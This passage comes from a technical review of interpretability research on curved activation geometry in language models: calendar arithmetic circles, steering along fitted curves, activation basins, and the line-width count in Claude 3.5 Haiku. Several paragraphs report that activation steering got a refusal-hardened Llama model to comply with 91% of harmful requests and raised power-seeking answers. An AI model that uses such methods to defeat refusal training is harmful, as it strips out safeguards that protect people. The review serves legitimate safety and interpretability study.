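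The figure of more than 60% includes outputs that are 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for calendar questions, where totals are always small. Numbering the weekdays was a bigger problem. With Monday as 1, patches into sums came out 4 too high, so they renumbered Monday as 5 to predict the patches in the other direction. For a later steering experiment, they got the most consistent results by numbering Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers weekdays. Choosing a numbering after seeing the results makes the weekday test much weaker than the one for months, where January is 1 throughout.

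The mistakes the model makes without patching also suggest that it is adding rather than rotating. A rotation has no starting point, so four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. With offsets of up to twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only about two thirds of those that wrapped past December.

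### Steering and the 28 neurons

The patches show that a month question produces an ordinary total. To find out how the model represents that total, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to read the cosine and sine of the total for every period up to 150. The probes clearly detected periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes also found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the calendar tasks. Neither 5 nor 10 divides 7, 12 or 24 evenly, so the calendar's own cycles don't explain why a model would use those two periods.

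They then used the probes to steer the calendar answers. For each period, they rotated the activation to the angle for a new total and kept the rest unchanged. On average this moved the answers to the intended months, days and hours, but only when they also made the radius ten times the model's own. An activation that far from natural ones may change the answer by overwhelming whatever else the model represents. Results for single prompts were also noisy, with steering mostly working for "seven months after January" and mostly failing for "three months after January". The steering shows that these directions can influence the answer, but it is poor evidence that the model normally relies on them alone.

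The neurons are better evidence. At layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, write along vectors that lie largely in the answer subspace for plain addition. Nearly all the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent with some of the layer's neurons set to zero. The calendar tasks used offsets of up to one full cycle.

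| Task | No change | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer 18 MLP set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Plain addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

The fourth column is a strong control, since removing hundreds of times as many neurons did far less harm. The same 28 neurons therefore matter for calendar questions and for sums on ordinary inputs, without any steering or patching. Accuracy without them stayed well above chance, so the model must have another way to reach many of the answers. The researchers chose the cut-off for the 28 by eye. Most of the new errors in plain addition involved two large numbers, so they probably missed some neurons with long periods.

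The neurons also explain part of what Kantamneni and Tegmark left unexplained. In Llama, each neuron's activation is the product of two factors computed from its input. For 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor varies mainly with the starting value and the other mainly with the offset. Adding angles requires this kind of multiplication. The outputs of neurons with the same period then combine. For four hours after 18:00, the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to a vector that points to 2, the last digit of 22. Two neurons track whether the total is odd or even, and switching off just those two shifts probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

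So the model may well do the trigonometry that Engels and colleagues suspected, but on number circles rather than on the circles for weekdays and months. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model gets from 14 to February, so that step is still unexplained.

### How far the correction reaches

The claims that the plane encodes the starting day or month and that later layers use it both stand. Feucht and colleagues also found the input circle in their own model. But the original patches do not establish that the model adds by moving around that circle, and there is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B does not.

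Engels and colleagues intervened at the day or month token, mostly in layers before the model copies that information elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues intervened mainly at the last token around layer 18, after the copying. The results are compatible because a model can read August from a circle at one token and add 8 at another.

The models also differed: Engels's group used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht's group used only Llama 3.1 8B. This may matter, because Llama 3 8B missed just one of the 144 month questions and so showed almost none of the trouble with wrapping past December. The prompts and scoring differed too, which could explain the gap. Six of Mistral's 19 errors on months were on questions that did not wrap. Patching month questions into plain sums in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B would show whether they also add first.

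There is some evidence from other models on a different task. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to infer an offset from an example. For instance, if one conference runs from January to March, the model must name the month in which an equally long conference starting in May ends. They split the last-token activation into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months or on all three. In Llama 3.1 8B, the part that depends on all three became organised by the answer and began to affect the output at layers 17 to 18, the same depth at which Feucht and colleagues found the addition. The part that carries the offset transferred from questions about hours to questions about months, which also suggests that calendar tasks share a mechanism. But the analysis tested for organisation by the answer modulo 12,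 not by the unreduced total, so it does not show whether the models first compute a total such as 14.

Arora and colleagues also found clear geometric structure that the model did not seem to use. The parts of the activation that depend on the other two pairs of months were neatly organised by the interval between the months in each pair, but removing either part barely changed the model's accuracy.

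## Steering along a fitted curve: whether the points between concepts mean anything

Engels and colleagues moved activations to chosen places on the weekday circle, but natural prompts name only seven days. A curve fitted through those days also contains points between them, and steering gradually along it from one day to another passes through some of these points. They might represent something, such as late Monday evening or doubt between Monday and Tuesday, or they might be an artefact of fitting a curve through seven days.

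### Why a straight path leaves the circle

Ordinary steering moves in a straight line. If a and b are the average activations for two days, a fraction t of the way from one to the other is

h = (1 − t)a + tb

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two days k steps apart lies cos(180°k/7) from the centre.

| Steps between the days | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
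|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.22 |

The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is close to the circle, but the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is close to the centre. This second midpoint is 0.81 radii from Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.97 radii from Monday and Thursday, so it doesn't clearly indicate any day. Steering to it could also change the output through a dormant pathway, for reasons unrelated to weekdays. A path around the circle from Monday to Thursday would go through Tuesday and Wednesday.

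### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. Their tasks were questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They intervened in layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the model answers.

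1. Reduce the activations to their 64 leading principal components.
2. Average the activations for all questions with the same answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every average. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
4. Move along the curve in small steps from one average to another. At each step, replace the activation's 64 components with the point on the curve and keep the rest of the activation.

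They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to each day and to all other tokens combined. Taking the square root of each entry in these lists makes the straight-line distance between two lists proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The weekday outputs also formed a loop, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to the days next to its answer.

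If the two curves reflect the same structure, answers that are far apart on one should be far apart on the other. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. It also gives the total deviation of the steered outputs from the output curve. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this deviation over 50 steps with the Bhattacharyya distance, D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less.

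| Task | Averages on the curve | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight paths, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

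The comparison isn't quite fair because straight steering replaced the entire activation, while curved steering replaced only 64 components and kept the rest of the information about the prompt. Some of straight steering's extra deviation may therefore come from overwriting the context, which makes the curve's average advantage of 2.8 times hard to interpret. The geometry still predicts the jumps between distant days.

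A reverse test took a path along the output curve and used an optimiser, starting from the straight line, to search for activations that would produce those outputs. On a score where 1 means a path lies exactly on the activation curve, the optimised paths averaged 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the scores were only 0.47 and 0.24.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are views of one underlying conceptual structure, and suggest using positions on such curves as the basic units of causal analysis. But only the averages come from the model. For weekdays, the spline fills in the rest of both curves, so a low deviation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday means the output resembles an interpolated blend that the model may never produce without an intervention. The curve from Monday to Thursday also passes through the averages for Tuesday and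 Wednesday, which alone would give it an advantage over a straight line between Monday and Thursday.

Other methods find curved paths without a spline. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) re-expresses activations with a polynomial kernel, moves them in a straight line in the new coordinates, and converts the result back. Across two small models and eight behaviours, this method beat straight steering in ten comparisons, lost in five and tied in one. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but it raised a rudeness score by 26 points, compared with 86 for straight steering.

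In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learn a measure of distance under which activations are close if they lead to similar outputs, then steer along the shortest paths under that measure. For weekdays and months, this kept outputs closer to natural ones than steering along straight lines or splines did, but for letters and ages it did not. The methods also differ in how much they change, because theirs replaces the whole activation and the other two replace 64 components. They claim that a low-dimensional approximation is useful for steering, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

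### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs between days directly. They fitted the same kind of spline but steered much earlier, at the weekday's own token in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." To move a prompt about day s to the point σ(u) on the curve, they set

h′ = h + σ(u) − c_s

where c_s is the average activation for day s. The prompt therefore keeps whatever distinguishes it from the average. They chose ordinary sentences because a question about weekdays pushes the model to pick one. Weekday names received 74% of the next-token probability in Wurgaft and colleagues' questions and 2% in these sentences.

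As the activation moved around the ring at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly. After steering at layer 2, the steps became more pronounced with each later layer.

The contrast also appeared on Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions, between the weekday token at layer 2 and the last token at layer 28. These differ in content as well as depth, since the first holds the starting day and the second holds the answer. Steering the weekday token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onward, while steering the last token had no effect before layer 18. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that the model combines the day and the offset at around layer 18.

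Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity, meaning how much the layer 28 activation changes when the layer 2 activation moves slightly. Sensitivity had seven low points around the ring, one at each day. These low regions extended towards the centre and beyond the ring, like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the small movement | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
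|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong only along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only there. The small increases for random directions are still informative because moving in those directions doesn't turn one day into another.

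English has seven weekday names, so the steps might come entirely from the model's scores for those seven words. To check this in Llama, Gupta and colleagues blocked all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) and recomputed the output. The effect shrank considerably, but the seven steps remained, and they also appeared in random sets of tokens. The tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday names' vectors than a random token's would be. The weekday names therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

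### What might lie between the days

If the arcs between days mean something, some inputs should produce activations on them. Inputs that mention a time of day are obvious candidates, because Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "early morning" move a day's activation towards the previous day. If the ring represented continuous time, 24 hours would cover the whole gap between neighbouring days, about 51°.

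Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that combined a clock time with a day. The activations moved in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3°, or about three hours if the full circle represents a week. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The model represents the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the weekday plane.

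Steering confirmed this. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the difference between late and early times, with the part along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

Points between concepts might also represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favoured one day. Greater uncertainty moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the ring towards the other day. For days two steps apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43, while the angle stayed about a fifth of a day from the nearest spoke. The activations clustered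 near each of the two days, so averaging them all would give a point between the clusters, where few or no individual prompts had produced an activation.

For neighbouring days, whose arcs are the ones in question, the spokes were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The sentences also describe an uncertain schedule, which is different from the model being unsure of an answer. Wurgaft and colleagues have some evidence on the model's own uncertainty from Llama 3.1 70B. Larger offsets made the model less certain, and the average activations for these questions formed separate circles, stacked roughly into a cylinder. The model's uncertainty therefore also seems to move activations off the circle.

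Finally, Gupta and colleagues used 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday to look for anything else that might fill the arcs between days. The raw activations typically lay 0.65 of the ring's radius from their own day's average. Neighbouring averages were only 0.90 of a radius apart, so many activations fell between days. The researchers then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, leaving seven distinct clusters, because the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

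So activations from natural text do not systematically fill the arcs once this shift is removed. But removing it requires seven versions of each excerpt, and the model processes only one. In the raw activations, a point between the averages for Monday and Tuesday may be an ordinary activation for Monday in an unusual context. The same point can therefore be natural after one piece of text and off-distribution after another, and we can't tell which from a curve fitted to averages.

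### Plateaus and basins

Regions where small changes have little effect on later layers are called activation plateaus. They help to explain why early steering gives steps and late steering gives a slope. Let x run from 0 at Monday to 1 at Tuesday, and suppose the later layers turn it into

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 0.5)))

With k = 4, moving x from 0 to 0.3 raises s from 0.12 to 0.31. With k = 20, the same move raises s only from 0.00005 to 0.02, and nearly all the change comes between x = 0.3 and x = 0.7. If each layer sharpens the contrast a little, passing through many layers is like increasing k. In that case, the steps show that later layers treat the days as separate states, but layer 2 may still be able to store a position between them.

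In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew circles, centred on the origin, through activations from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They ran every point on each circle through several layers and measured how far neighbouring points spread apart. Natural activations lay in basins, where points spread less than in the surrounding regions. A barrier where points spread quickly usually separated two natural activations.

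For comparison, Finlayson and colleagues made artificial activations with the same average and correlations between dimensions as natural ones. Two artificial activations generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The artificial activations also changed length abnormally in the first layers after insertion, then gradually began to change like natural ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign of error correction, in which later layers move unusual activations towards natural regions.

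Gupta and colleagues read low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is natural, although they acknowledge that the link is not firmly established. Finlayson and colleagues' experiments complicate the weekday result, because the rate of spreading at a single activation did not separate natural activations from artificial ones. The high-sensitivity barriers between days are better evidence for seven separate states, because the artificial pairs lacked them.

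Basins may also explain why straight steering works as often as it does, since an activation only has to land in the right basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues moved only the first token of a response into the basin for refusals, and the model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?" They also steered from English to Chinese, choosing a strength for each token that would move its activation to the bottom of the next basin. On a new source of text, the most likely next token was in a non-Chinese script 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength and 18.7% for an untuned one. Most of the improvement over the untuned strength came from tuning the fixed strength, so the result only modestly supports basins as the explanation.

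### Activations that no prompt produces

If later layers correct small errors, a steered activation may not need to be one that the model could produce from a prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that adding a steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts and finitely many activations that they can produce at a given layer. These are isolated points in a continuous space. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s) and r(s′) be their activations, v the steering vector and Θ the model's weights. Then

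g(Θ) = ‖r(s) + v − r(s′)‖²

is zero only if steering the first prompt exactly reproduces the second prompt's activation. In a transformer with smooth activation functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The proof therefore needs just one choice of weights for which g is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one. This covers randomly initialised models, and an earlier result extends it to models after training.

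The proof also holds when v is the difference between two averages, as it is in most steering. Someone could choose v so that the steered activation equals another prompt's activation at one token, but the two would almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tested three small chat models with an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It succeeded on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they picked the closest token at each position anyway, the result was usually the original prompt. Running the model on that prompt gave its ordinary response, such as a refusal, rather than the steered one.

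### Does an exact match matter?

The theorem has few implications for behaviour, because it also applies to a steering vector a billion times shorter than usual, which would barely change the output. An activation can differ from every natural one and still lie on the same plateau as one of them, in which case later layers would process the two almost identically. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so exact matches are possible in principle.

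Near matches are hard to define because two activations can be relatively close and still lie on opposite sides of the boundary between refusal and compliance. In their experiment, the prompt whose activation was closest to the steered one by ordinary distance produced a refusal, while the steered activation produced compliance. A useful test would compare the two activations' effects on later layers as well as the distance between them.

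Steering along a fitted curve can still give the model activations that no prompt produces. The theorem covers adding vectors, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues replace activations. But even their seven weekday averages are probably not activations that a prompt produces, because an average of many activations is unlikely to equal any one of them. The model seems to treat these averages like natural activations, which matters more than whether a prompt produces them.

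Success at steering a model into bad behaviour is poor evidence that a prompt can do the same. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to resist changes to its internal activations. They gave it 572 harmful requests and forced each reply to begin with "Here", which made most of the other models comply. By an automatic check for refusal phrases, this model never complied, but steering made it comply 91% of the time.

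### Quantities with natural values in between

Weekdays are an unusually hard case for a continuous curve because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that does have intermediate values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution.

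With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 could bring the mean to 500, but it made the predicted distribution much too wide. Steering along the curve largely preserved the width. A researcher can check this result against an ordinary input, a list with a mean of 500, but no such input exists for a point between two days on the weekday ring.

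A wide distribution can also arise without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list's mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight steering may therefore produce a state similar to one the model enters when the evidence changes. That state would still be too wide for someone who wanted a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

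Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar advantage in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The decoded frame halfway along a straight path between two positions showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car. When they followed the curve instead, the car moved smoothly up the hill. They had fitted this curve to frames from positions throughout the valley, so its intermediate points correspond closely to real inputs. The intermediate points on their curve for ages do too, because it has an average for every year from 10 to 100.

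For such quantities, natural inputs give the intermediate points meaning, and smooth steering is further evidence that the model can use them. For weekdays, smooth steering at layer 28 shows that a researcher can shift probability from one day to the next in an orderly way, which is useful for control. It does not show that the model ever represents anything between two days, and the tests with clock times, uncertain schedules and web text found no sign that it does.

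## Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a curved count traced through the mechanism that uses it

The number of characters in a line, like the mean of a list of numbers, has natural values all along its curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, from the attention heads that build it to the heads that read it and the prediction that depends on it. They could therefore check the curve against the model's weights as well as against interventions.

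Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. This is hard because its input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

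The main example is a text with a limit of 50 characters per line, whose last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop needs ten more, so the right prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

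### Building the count

Each token's embedding already contains its length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers roughly add these lengths up. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends to the last newline and writes a count of 5 to 20 characters. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line probably has about eight tokens of about five characters each, so the head writes a count of about 40. It then adjusts this estimate based on whether the recent tokens are long or short.

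The combined outputs of five attention heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.93), and those of eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%. Each first-layer head's output lies close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe after the second layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't establish that the model has a single "character count direction". A linear probe can succeed on such a curve for the same reason that you can work out how far you have climbed a spiral staircase from your height alone, even though you have also been going round.

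### Why a curve separates counts better

Suppose a model has to distinguish 150 counts using vectors no longer than 1. (Transformers normalise activations before using them, so longer vectors would gain little.) On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 2/149 apart. On a circle they are 2.4° apart, a distance of 2 sin 1.2°. The model can do better still with a second circle, in two more dimensions, on which the count moves five times as fast:

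v(n) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2, where θ = 2.4° × n

| Arrangement of the 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles | 4 | 0.151 |

Neighbours are now about eleven times as far apart as on the line. The cost is that some distant counts become similar. For counts d characters apart, the cosine similarity is

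(cos(2.4° × d) + cos(12° × d))/2

The similarity between two vectors is −0.10 when their counts differ by 15 characters and 0.65 when they differ by 30, so the vector for 30 characters is more like the one for 60 than the one for 45. Haiku's count vectors have fainter ripples of this kind, with similarity falling and then rising again as the counts get further apart. Gurnee and colleagues started from an ideal arrangement in which each count's vector resembles only those of neighbouring counts, and showed that the best approximation of it in a few dimensions also has ripples.

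The curve doesn't make the count exact. After the second layer, probes typically miss it by about 5 characters, although later layers sharpen it.

### Comparing the count with the width

At each newline, the model stores the length of the line that just ended. An attention head can compare this width with the current count only through a dot product. If each number were stored along a single direction, the dot product would in effect multiply them. The score would be 2,250 for 45 characters of a 50-character line and 3,360 for 42 characters of an 80-character line, even though the second line has far more room left.

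On a circle, the dot product depends on the difference between two angles. Let a count of i have the angle 2.4° × i and a width of k the angle 2.4° × k, and suppose the head first rotates the count forward by five characters. The score is then

cos(2.4° × (i + 5 − k))

It is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. One circle gives a broad peak, and further dimensions can make it narrower.

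Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose weights align each character count with a slightly larger line width. They trained a probe for every count and every width, then multiplied the probes' vectors by a head's query and key weights, the two matrices that determine where it attends. Before this step, the vectors for a count and a width were most similar when the two were equal, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. The weights of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

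One such head would not be enough to distinguish the counts, since the first one the researchers describe has similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads rotate the count by different amounts and are most informative over different ranges. The sum of the heads' outputs is a two-dimensional curve along which the values are evenly spaced. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, because a single head could not supply enough curvature.

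About 90% of the way through the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both curves are much flatter. If r characters remain and the next word needs n, the line should break when n − r is greater than 0, and a flat boundary now separates those cases from the rest. A boundary taken from the average activations identified line breaks in individual cases with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors arise because Haiku expects a different next word from the one that follows.

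### Ten features or one curve

The researchers first tried probes and patching, with little success, and were not looking for curves when they found these results. They were training one-dimensional probes, some of them for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect the model to store the line width only at newlines.

A dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once, includes ten features that track the position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. At most positions, two of the features are active. Together the ten cover the curve, and activations rebuilt from them follow it closely, with slight bends near each feature's own vector.

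A researcher who looked at one of these features alone would find a detector for lines of about 45 characters, but would not see that it belongs to a family or that an attention head rotates the whole family together. Describing that rotation through features requires a separate interaction for each pair of count and width features, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Describing it with the curve requires only one rotation, but a researcher can draw the curve only after working out which variable to average over. Averaging also hides detail. Of three features that respond at around 20 to 45 characters, one is active at every line width, one prefers wide lines, and one prefers positions near the end of the line.

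The tiling might also depend on the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed that an autoencoder trained on a circle can slightly lower its loss by using more features that each cover a smaller part of the circle, perhaps at the expense of rarer features. This does not seem to have happened in Haiku, where dictionaries of three sizes divided the count into very similar ranges.

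In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the autoencoders spread curves over many more features than the curves have dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done to find the weekday circle, did not cleanly separate three known curves. Grouping them using statistics on which features are active together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues add that turning up a single feature tends to push an activation off the curve, which may be why steering with one feature is often unreliable.

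### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the leading dimensions of the count subspace at one early layer and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random dimensions. Deleting the count dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. This suggests that the deletion didn't also remove unrelated features, since losing those should have harmed other predictions too.

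They also patched the count in the aluminum example. If μ_c is the average activation at a count of c, the patch is

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers applied the intervention to the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, setting the count at the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to control whether Haiku predicted a line break. The same two tests also worked later in the model, on the two-dimensional subspace that represents the space remaining on the line.

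These interventions establish that the subspace contains the count and that later layers use it. Their success doesn't depend on the curve, because replacing one of the 150 averages with another could work just as well if the averages were scattered in no order across the same six dimensions. The evidence that Haiku computes with the curve comes mainly from the attention weights, which rotate one ordered set of vectors to align with another.

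Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, show how much this distinction can matter. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variance of the average activations for each count, and the averages formed a rough helix. Deleting these dimensions raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect. Todd and colleagues then fitted three probes, two for position on a circle and one for the count itself, which together describe an idealised helix. Deleting the probes' three directions had little effect at widths up to 150, perhaps because the model represents the count along different directions from those where it is best decoded.

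The researchers next trained the model to place its counts on the idealised helix, without training it to predict line breaks. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training it to place the counts evenly along a straight line reduced the error to 8.4, so most of the gain did not require a helix. When they copied only the helix coordinates from the retrained model into the original, the error was still 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes outside those coordinates.

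### Errors predicted from the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, the marker "@@" can come just before a line's real content. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to this marker instead, so the same marker in ordinary prose might make the model count from the wrong place. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length made the heads attend to the marker as well as the newline, and disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with the arrowheads that make a drawn line look longer or shorter.

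The marker might instead have made a newline less likely just by suggesting computer code. To see how specific the effect was, the researchers inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same places. The newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt, and it remained the top prediction after most insertions. A few pairs disrupted this prediction badly, and most of these also looked like code or delimiters. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, but a pair that suggests code could draw that attention and independently make a newline less likely.

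A different task, which asked Haiku which of two texts was shorter, gives better evidence. A "@@" in one text could mislead Haiku, but if the part after the marker was longer than the other text, Haiku chose the other text as shorter. This fits a count that starts at the marker, and a general association between "@@" and code would not explain it.

The illusions also avoid the problem of off-distribution activations, because they change only the prompt.

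### How far the agreement reaches

A dormant pathway is a much less likely explanation for the line-break results than for a steering vector's effect. The attention weights align the count with the width at a useful offset, deleting the count mainly harms newline prediction, and a marker that diverts the counting heads' attention causes a counting error. The weights also show the rotation directly, which the patches on the weekday circle could not do.

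The curve, the patches and the analysis of the weights all use labels for the same count, so the evidence is not fully independent. The illusions are the most independent test, but they support the claim about where the heads start counting more than any claim about the count's shape. Gurnee and colleagues also leave parts of the behaviour unexplained, including how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one width and what it does when the next word has more than one token.

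T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models but did not test them by intervention. In text wrapped at 150 characters, the curves in one model from each family made a full turn about every 155 characters. This is close to the line length, which suggests that the apparent period may depend on the range of counts studied. Todd and colleagues found a similar dependence in Llama, where an idealised helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% when they extended the range to 300.

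The mechanism also appears in other counting tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three attention heads that each respond most at a different stage of the sentence, and whose combined output grows as the end approaches. In prompts with several random strings of equal length, the same heads compare the current position with the length of the earlier strings, and the model represents the two quantities on aligned curves like those in Haiku.

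Dunefsky and colleagues tested where the model stores the target length. They used strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activations at the end of each earlier string with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. This whole-state patch supports the claim that the model stores the target length at those positions, but it doesn't test whether the prediction depends on the curve.

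*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Qwen compares the sizes of numbers using a linear representation rather than the curved structure that its number activations also have.

Even in Haiku, a six-dimensional linear subspace contains nearly all of the curve, and attention heads rotate the curve with ordinary matrices, so linear tools were enough to isolate and patch the count.

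## Indirect objects in GPT-2: an effect produced through a dormant pathway

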